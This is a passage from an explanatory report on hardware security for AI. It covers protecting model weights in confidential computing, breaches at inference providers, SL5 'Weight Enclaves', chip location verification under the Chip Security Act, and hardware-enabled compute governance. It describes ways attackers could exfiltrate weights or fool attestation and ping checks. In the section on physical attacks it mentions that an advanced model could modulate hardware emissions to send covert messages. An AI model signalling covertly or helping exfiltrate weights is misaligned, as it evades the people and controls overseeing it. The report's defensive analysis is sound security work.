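Apple also pays more attention to physical tampering than most. It takes X-ray and optical scans of the servers' circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and repeats the scans on a sample of servers after installation.

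Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited Meta's service, found that Meta's attestations didn't include a fresh random number from the user's device, so an attacker who extracted a key from one machine could have kept reusing an old attestation. Meta fixed this. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor.

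### Why hiding prompts is different from hiding weights

A private AI cloud protects users from the company that runs the model. That company normally controls the weights too, and the service doesn't have to hide them from the company's staff. An employee might be able to copy the weights from storage without accessing a user's prompt. The user's phone wouldn't detect the copying, because it checks only the software that will handle the prompt.

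A compromised server reveals the prompts that pass through it, and a company can limit the damage by spreading each user's requests over many servers and deleting the requests quickly. But the server, or the small group it belongs to, holds the whole model, so a thief has to succeed only once, on any of the machines that run it.

Unlike hiding weights, hiding prompts also makes misuse harder to spot. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when people probe a model's safeguards from several accounts. An AI company may also want to catch customers who collect answers to train an imitation of its model. A service that hides every prompt could therefore make this slower kind of copying easier, even if the weights are well protected.

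### What OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of Private Inference, the company's confidential inference product, with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that it processes prompts and answers in attested hardware meant to keep even OpenAI's own engineers from seeing inside. The product was at the alpha stage, with no date for general release, and OpenAI was still adding confidential computing capacity. OpenAI's job listing *Software Engineer, Private Computing* mentions plans to use the technology in ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices.

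Anthropic's newest product in this area, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, protects stored data rather than prompts the model is processing. Customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends its findings directly to them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Anthropic announced the product in September and planned to make it fully available in the fall.

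These products concern customers' data, so they reveal little about how either company protects its weights. A company could well use confidential computing for its weights without announcing it. Anthropic helped write a detailed, published design for protecting weights this way, but the design isn't evidence that a working service exists.

Anthropic and OpenAI also took different approaches to monitoring. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff don't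 see the prompts even then, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires OpenAI to report.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. That seems plausible for automated checks, since an attestation could show that the approved filter was running. Human review is harder because, when the filter gets something wrong, OpenAI can look at the context only if the customer chooses to share it.

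### Two breaches at smaller providers

Some smaller companies already sell inference inside TEEs. Incidents at two of them in November 2026 show how such a service can fail even when the hardware works. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes both incidents.

The breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. A researcher, HD Moore, uncovered the problem by planting fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watching for anyone who tried to use them.

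At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the TEE. The company served models with SGLang, an open-source inference program. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can run code hidden in the data it receives, so operators are supposed to put it behind a password, but NEAR AI hadn't set one. A second bug, in the company's own software, let outside requests through. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code.

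An attacker who can run code inside the TEE may be able to read whatever the model server can read, including secret weights. Attestation might not reveal the attack, because the vulnerable program was the approved one. A volunteer reviewer had noticed the missing password in August but not the rest of the attack path. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers build on.

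### What SL4 and SL5 would require

For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND sets three requirements for the TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize as follows:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated inside the TEE and stays there.
- The code inside the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it doesn't leak the weights.

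Current products have trouble meeting the first requirement because their makers exclude most physical attacks from their threat models. The requirement about keys effectively forces the owner to put the key service inside the TEE, which is the hardest of the three locations to engineer. The audit requirement can be met today, but the NEAR AI breach shows that the audit has to cover all open-source software in the TEE.

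The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. It would have companies keep their most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves," which are groups of machines and much larger than the enclaves inside a processor. Each Weight Enclave would be in a single building and run only tested and signed code. It would be part of a network that has no connection to the outside world and that the company uses to develop and train models and run them internally.

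The standard is therefore meant mainly for an AI company that is close to automating its own research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. It is not a plan for selling access to a model over the internet. If the company also sold access to the same model, it would have to keep copies on less protected machines, and a thief would presumably target those.

Accelerators in a Weight Enclave need five hardware features. The last column shows how NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs compare:

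| Required feature | What it is meant to stop | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust with its own identity, key storage and attestation | A fake or altered accelerator passing as genuine | Has one |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | The host reading the weights | Isolation depends on the main processor's TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone tapping the connections | Encrypts NVLink |
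| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | Someone opening and probing the chip | Physical attacks are outside NVIDIA's threat model |
| Checks that only authorized code runs | The host running its own program on the weights | Checks depend on the main processor's TEE |

### Dependence on the main processor

Blackwell's reliance on the main processor matters because TEE.fail broke the TEEs on current Intel and AMD servers.

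Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to stay secure even when the host is completely compromised. Data would arrive still encrypted by its original sender. The accelerator would block the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the data, compute, and encrypt the results before restoring access. The host couldn't override this, even with full administrator rights. Accelerators working together would also verify each other directly instead of relying on the host.

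### Physical attacks

The draft calls for tamper detection wherever readable data exists, not just around the root of trust, and suggests that a chip could respond to tampering by erasing its secrets. Chip makers would also have to protect the design and manufacturing process, because a backdoor added at the factory could bypass every other security feature.

Until such chips exist, much of the protection has to come from the building's physical security. At least two authorized people must be present in the areas that hold these machines. Shielded racks must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, so that outsiders can't learn secrets from them. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to send covert messages.

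### Authorized operations that leak data together

A model's work consists of many small operations, and the host tells the accelerator which ones to run, in what order and on which data. Even with signature checks on every program, an attacker who controls the host might combine approved operations to do something nobody approved. The draft calls this a composition attack.

Suppose an accelerator allows one operation that copies a block of numbers and another that sends a block out as part of an answer. Normal work requires both. If the host uses the first to copy a block of weights into the space reserved for answers, the second will send out the weights, even though both operations have valid signatures and work as designed.

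Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, is one possible answer. Its security doesn't depend on trusting the main processor, because the accelerator controls access to its own memory. The firmware also verifies the order of tasks as well as each task's code. In the example, the host could still request the copy, but the firmware would refuse because the approved sequence doesn't contain that step. The design shows that this kind of protection is possible, but a company that uses other chips would need their makers to build something similar.

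The other answer uses fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and engineers can fuse several into one larger program, usually to save time. A company could allow only a small set of fused kernels and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in any combination. The host would then have far fewer pieces to rearrange. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but the company's engineers would have to rewrite and verify a lot of code.

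Both approaches should suit inference best, because a model repeats nearly the same steps for every token. But researchers who train models or study their internal workings often change their code, and each change could require new approval. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both approaches for this kind of work as an open question.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Any of these protections might fail without anyone noticing. The draft therefore adds a hardware limit on how much data can leave a Weight Enclave per second. The limit works because a model's weights are enormous and its answers are small. A model of 1 TB has about 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. At 1 megabit per second, copying it out would take:

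1 TB = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds

8 × 10⁶ seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 93 days

The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token, which is a lot for researchers inside one company. The thief would need the whole connection for three months, which would leave no room for legitimate traffic and give monitoring plenty of time to catch the theft.

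Higher limits quickly become useless, especially for smaller models:

| Limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |

The draft doesn't set a number because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker. A company can keep the limit low by processing results before they leave. It could send only the final answer, without the model's written reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. The model could also send out just a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

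A thief could shorten the 93 days. Rounding each 16-bit weight to 4 bits would cut the time to about 23 days and might still leave a useful model. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need to leak only the key, which would take less than a thousandth of a second, so the owner has to guard encrypted copies too. The limit also doesn't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's permitted answers.

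The limit also creates problems for honest users. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centers, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the limit has to travel between Weight Enclaves on encrypted physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

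### Why chip features have to be requested years ahead

Designers have to build memory isolation and tamper protection into a chip before tapeout, when the final design goes to the factory, whereas a company can add a bandwidth limit to an existing data center. Manufacturing, testing and installation follow tapeout. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell AI companies to approach chip makers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion and to write the security features into purchase contracts. When the chips arrive, the buyer should test a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

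About five years passed between the Graviton design for confidential GPUs and the H100's confidential mode, and encryption between GPUs did not arrive until Blackwell. Even OpenAI's public request in May 2024 came only four to five years before the SL5 target of 2028 or 2029. A company that first asked for a new feature at the end of 2026 would probably be too late for chips installed in 2028, and could easily miss 2029.

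The draft is intended to help companies get the parts with long lead times ready, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the SL5 Task Force, warns that on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, which would be when the weights are most worth stealing.

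If suitable accelerators aren't available in time, a company could still combine verified kernels, a strict bandwidth limit and a heavily guarded building. None of these needs a new chip, but the building, like a new chip, has to be planned years ahead. The company would then rely on its guards and staff to stop the physical attacks that its chips can't withstand.

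## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is within a certain distance of a known server, as long as nobody has copied its secret key. That is usually enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore hasn't ended up in Shenzhen. The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips.

### How chips go missing

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips where the sale is legal and reselling them. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates that to one or two leading AI supercomputers'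 worth. Tavenner doesn't say who made the estimate, but the interview mentions that researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS have built statistical models of the total.

Any such figure is uncertain because it has to include smuggling that nobody has detected. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if those schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times if they account for a tenth. Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

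The way companies make and sell AI chips helps smugglers. American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US law enforcement has few chances to step in. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and smugglers can divert it at any of these sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks for diversion using trade records, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers. Location checks would give BIS another source of leads.

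### How a ping check works

GPS is a poor fit for this job. Its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls, and they are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
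2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

The signature shows which chip answered, and the new random number rules out an answer prepared in advance.

The delay then limits how far away the chip can be. Call the distance d, the measured time t and the signal's top speed v. The message has to travel to the chip and back, which is a distance of at least 2d, so:

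t ≥ 2d / v

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the server is in Singapore, and a customer claims to keep a chip about 30 km away, across the strait in Malaysia. The signed answer arrives after 2 milliseconds:

d ≤ 200 × 2 / 2 = 200 km

The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The server still hasn't confirmed the customer's exact claim, since the chip could be anywhere within 200 km, including parts of Indonesia.

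| Time until the answer arrives | Farthest the chip can be | What the Singapore server learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | The chip is in Singapore or just across the water |
| 2 ms | 200 km | It is in the region, and not in mainland China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It is still not in mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen |

A more cautious calculation uses a higher speed, because a smuggler could beat fiber with a chain of microwave towers. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 2-millisecond answer limits the distance to 300 km instead of 200, and an answer from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 milliseconds. Several servers in different cities can narrow the location further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

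### Why a smuggler can't fake a short delay

The owner of a chip can easily delay its replies, but no one can make a signal travel faster than light. The owner can therefore make a chip in Shenzhen seem farther from Singapore than it is, but not closer.

Ordinary network trouble may also make an honest owner's chip fail the test, but it shouldn't help a chip that is too far away pass. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and busy equipment holds messages up, so a chip 30 km away might take 30 milliseconds to answer on a bad day. The server can repeat the test many times and keep only the shortest delay, since one fast answer is enough to prove that the chip is near.

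All of this assumes that the chip itself sent the answer. A smuggler who copied the chip's private key could put it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every ping on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The timing would then give the computer's location instead of the chip's. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access could extract attestation keys from server processors, and a smuggler can keep the chip for as long as an attack takes.

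*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of the key, because the quirks should be harder to copy. The method recognized the same GPU up to 100% of the time, but only in small-scale tests. A usable version would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips over a network.

An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly confirm that their neighbors are still there. This shows that the systems are still together but not where they are, so a thief would have to move the whole group at once to evade it. It would be good at catching someone who removes a few servers from a data center, but probably not someone who diverts an entire shipment before installation.

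### What CSET found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of the options. It assesses whether five families of methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria.

| Family | Method | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Someone visits the site and checks the chips | Yes |
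| Mail-in inspections | The owner sends chips in | No |
| Video inspections | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation | Ping-based | Yes |
| Geolocation | GPS-based | No |
| Geolocation | Topology-based, which infers location from the networks a chip connects to | No |

Every method that failed did so at least partly on security, and some also weren't accurate or verifiable enough.

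The CSET team compared the two remaining methods, ping checks and physical inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would catch. Physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. The result holds across many different assumptions, though all the scenarios share the same basic model of how smuggling works. Ping checks also scale better, because a server can ping another thousand chips at little extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to them.

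CSET still wants inspections as a follow-up. A ping check can't show why a chip didn't respond. If a buyer has 1,000 chips and 940 respond, the other 60 may be broken, in storage as spares, cut off from the internet for security, or in China. The ping check identifies which site BIS needs to visit, and inspectors find out there what happened to the chips.

The report is also frank about the method's "significant shortcomings," which it believes have had too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) relays some of them:

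- The accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is 32 km, or about a third of a millisecond of round trip in fiber, so the check can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart.
- It can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every chip would pass.
- A well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

Limited accuracy matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip moved from there to just across the border could still respond within 2 milliseconds. A server in Hanoi would need a much shorter time limit than one in Singapore, and chips that hadn't moved would fail the check more often.

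*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial," and is probably counting more of what enforcement needs. The IAPS figure looks optimistic for a worldwide system that has to withstand smugglers.

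CSET also recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and for reporting any found elsewhere. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would have to report on its own customers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

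The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the revised text at length and compares its deadlines with those of the original:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
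|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce sets rules for reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

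The mechanism has to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with techniques that exist when the bill becomes law. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The options include ping checks and periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) also lists company attestations, which here seem to mean a company's own statements about its chips, not signed reports from hardware. According to Faisal, inventory monitoring would count too. Commerce could therefore comply with the law by choosing a method that CSET found too easy to cheat.

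The reporting rule may be the most useful part, because owners would have to explain why a chip had stopped responding. It would require a report to BIS whenever there is evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip hasn't been diverted.

Rehman, who has no legal background, points out two weaknesses. First, audits only have to be "periodic," so a site may have time to hide a problem before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, also visit at random or at very short notice. Second, stronger mechanisms don't become compulsory for four years, which is a long time in AI. The deadlines are upper limits, though, so Commerce could act sooner.

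In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and he gave it on December 3. As of December 4, the final text of the defense bill was still unpublished but expected within days. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law but hasn't yet, and its wording may differ from the March version.

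The two companion bills address problems that a location check can't. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the equipment used to make advanced chips.

### Does NVIDIA think it can be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

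Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, gives a different account. According to Newsroom America's summary of his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral.

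According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the communication hardware that location verification needs, so NVIDIA would only have to issue a firmware update. NVIDIA has also built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, an optional service it announced in December 2025. The service runs a small program on each server that sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud, and it uses attestation to confirm that the GPUs are genuine.

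On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. NVIDIA said customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

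It isn't clear how hard Fleet Intelligence would be to fool. Attestation alone doesn't show where a GPU is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool also uses communication delays, which would bring it closer to a ping check. But the program that collects the data runs on the owner's server, so a dishonest owner could tamper with anything the GPU hasn't signed. Voltgrid News reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. That would leave out Hopper chips such as the H100, even though they can attest for confidential computing.

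NVIDIA hasn't given a start date or explained what will happen to a company that refuses. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler could set up a different kind of company to buy chips. It will probably affect many honest operators before it affects smugglers. International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA reseller, has its Asian hub in Malaysia, where new US rules from November require a license for advanced chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that the reseller's sales chief called the new requirements "another hurdle" but said the company would gladly use the tool if it helped customers get approval.

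Whatever its flaws, the announcement makes it hard to argue that checking a chip's location is infeasible. It is still unclear whether a check can work against an owner who wants to defeat it.

### Backdoors and kill switches

NVIDIA's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Buyers abroad may well worry that a chip that responds to an American server could also accept commands from one.

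The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies on behalf of the bill's supporters that the law "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the law as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The passage doesn't ban such mechanisms, so a chip maker could still add one.

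The supporters have a stronger case on the ping check itself, which only requires a chip to return a signature. The check reveals the chip's identity and roughly how far it is from the server, but nothing about the data the chip is processing. Owners whose networks have no outside connection could use on-site audits instead.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises a different concern, that the requirement would give attackers a new target. It also criticizes using the defense bill because that cuts debate short. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, likewise argued that the bill could do more harm than good. The concern about attacks is reasonable. A ping check adds code that reads messages from a network, and the 18-year-old flaw in UEFI network booting showed how such code can go wrong. Records of where the world's AI chips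 are would also be valuable to spies. Careful engineering can reduce both risks. The code that answers pings can be very small, and it doesn't need access to the chip's working memory.

Critics who fear that location checks will lead to stricter controls have some evidence too. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify that license before the chip could connect. A license that could expire or be withdrawn would be much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act.

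### What the work requires from hardware specialists

A basic ping check is a modest software project, but making one that stays reliable for years in a smuggler's possession takes four kinds of hardware security work.

**Key storage** determines how much an attacker gains from a successful attack. Designers have to protect each chip's signing key from side channels and fault injection, and limit the damage when one key leaks. If every chip has a separate key that takes days of skilled work to extract, a smuggler with 5,000 chips has to repeat that work 5,000 times. The smuggler would need to succeed only once if a single master key could sign for all of them.

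**Secure firmware** keeps the owner from replacing the code that answers pings. That code should run on one of the chip's own security processors, out of reach of the server's operating system. Secure boot has to reject altered versions, and the chip must refuse to load firmware older than the check. Chips already in the field are harder to secure because their owners have to install the update, which smugglers won't do.

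**Tamper response** determines what happens when someone opens the package. A chip could erase its location key, much as hardware security modules erase the keys they hold. It would then fail every later ping, and its owner would have to account for it. The chip could still compute normally, so this wouldn't be a kill switch. False alarms would be hard to avoid in chips that spend years in hot, vibrating racks, and an honest owner would face an investigation after each one.

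**Protocol design** has to account for signing time. A security processor may need several milliseconds to produce a signature, which the server can't distinguish from travel time. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the distance limit grows by 500 km, which would be tolerable in Singapore but would make the limit useless in Hanoi. Subtracting a standard 5 milliseconds is dangerous, because a smuggler who had extracted the key could sign on a faster computer and use the time saved to hide extra distance.

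In a better design, the chip and the server first agree on a temporary secret, and the chip proves its identity with a slow signature. The server then sends its random number, and the chip answers almost instantly with a short code computed from the number and the secret. The server times only this quick step to estimate the distance. The temporary secret needs as much protection as the permanent key, because an owner who could read it out of the chip could give it to an accomplice next to the server.

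## Can a chip prove what it is computing?

A data-center chip can already sign a statement of which software it loaded, but no chip on sale produces one strong enough to convince a government that distrusts the chip's owner. Location checks don't solve this problem, because a chip can stay where its owner said it would and still train a model that an agreement forbids.

### What an inspector would want to know

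Governments currently rely on AI companies to report their own computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such a figure.

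A treaty would probably need more than a total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets a country deploy a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks to international security. An inspector would have to find out which models, data and code the developer used, and could then run tests on them. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) notes that customers also have no reliable way to notice if a company swaps in a cheaper model, or one that never went through its safety tests.

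| Question | What a signed record could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation did the developer use? | A count of operations on the chips that keep records | Work on other chips |
| Was it training or inference? | Which program ran | What people did with the answers |
| Which model ran? | A hash of its weights and code | Whether the model is dangerous |
| Which data went into training? | Hashes of the files | What the files contain, unless someone examines them |
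| Did the model pass a safety test? | That a certain test gave a certain score | Whether the test was any good |

Attestation can therefore establish what ran, but not whether the result was harmful. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that even a chip that provably does nothing but inference could be helping someone plan a cyberattack. Counting operations can also miss harmful uses. No limit on computation would catch the training in an experiment cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, where researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

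### Signed records from today's GPUs

The quickest option is to use the confidential mode that commercial GPUs already have. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how this could work for a training run:

1. The main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software they started with, using the keys in their hardware.
2. They also sign a temporary session key, which then signs all the code and data that the developer loads for training.
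3. The developer gives an auditor the detailed logs, along with the code and data.
4. The auditor checks them against the signatures and decides whether the run followed the rules.

The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on systems like this in 2025. Few AI companies would accept this version, because the auditor sees everything. A later version could run the check inside the TEE and give the auditor only a signed certificate that the run passed.

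These records cover only the work a developer chooses to record. The same chips could run something else the next day, so an inspector would also need an account of what each chip did the rest of the time.

Ansari says this kind of attestation needs more research, partly because confidential computing supposedly worked on only one GPU at a time. That reason is out of date, since NVIDIA's newer systems can protect several GPUs together. But large training runs still use thousands of GPUs, and who owns those GPUs is a more serious problem.

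### When the owner is the adversary

Attestation is especially fragile when the chips belong to a government that is trying to hide a training run. Ruiloba Portilla explains that secure boot only has to stop anyone from replacing a public key. Attestation requires the chip to keep a private key secret from the chip's owner, and TEE.fail showed that current server processors can't reliably do this.

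Ansari divides the possible cheaters into companies, well-funded groups in permissive countries, and states. Companies would mostly try software attacks that signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can largely prevent. A state could open and alter chips in a specialized laboratory, but probably not thousands of them. It would do better to plant a backdoor during design or manufacturing, because every chip from that production run would then carry it.

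Ansari doesn't think the protection has to be unbreakable. For companies and other private groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For states, cheating has to leave evidence that an inspector could find later, which is also how nuclear inspections work. This is a more realistic goal than a perfect chip, but a forged attestation leaves no such evidence because it looks just like a genuine one.

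### Licenses that run out

A license would limit what a chip can do rather than record its activity. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance once its license expired. Intel already uses similar licenses to sell some processor features.

The researcher James Petrie has proposed a more deeply embedded version, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block would work roughly like this:

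1. The block produces a fresh random number.
2. The licensing authority signs a license that includes this number, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance shrinks as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block stops the circuit it controls, and the chip no longer works properly.

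At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against side channels and fault injection, judging by what such protection takes in smartcards and payment terminals.

A license for a single chip also can't enforce a limit on a whole training run. Suppose a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. To reach the EU's threshold would take:

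10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 289,000 chip-days

About 2,900 chips could do this in 100 days. Each would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, the same as a chip that spent those 100 days answering customers' questions at the same rate, so a counter on one chip would show the same total in both cases. Developers could also report one training run as several smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have passed as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. The mechanism therefore has to identify which chips were working together.

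### A second processor in a sealed case

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to solve this problem. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed sealing each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this "guarantee processor," which could count, encrypt or block it.

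The guarantee processors would also identify themselves to each other and encrypt the traffic between their accelerators. They could then add up the operations in a run across thousands of chips without counting any twice. Other rules could limit the size of the training data, require a safety test during training, or allow only other flexHEG chips to decrypt the weights. The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could change them later.

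The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 computing units and check the results.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the promise it has to support. If an inspector only wants to know what a chip did in the past, a tamper-evident case is enough, because it shows whether someone has opened it. A promise about what the chip will do in the future needs a case that responds to tampering, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could break open a tamper-evident one and keep using the chip. On detecting an intrusion, the responsive case would erase its keys and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing tiny fuses on the chip. In another version, the device derives its key from random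 physical irregularities in the case, so damaging the case destroys the key.

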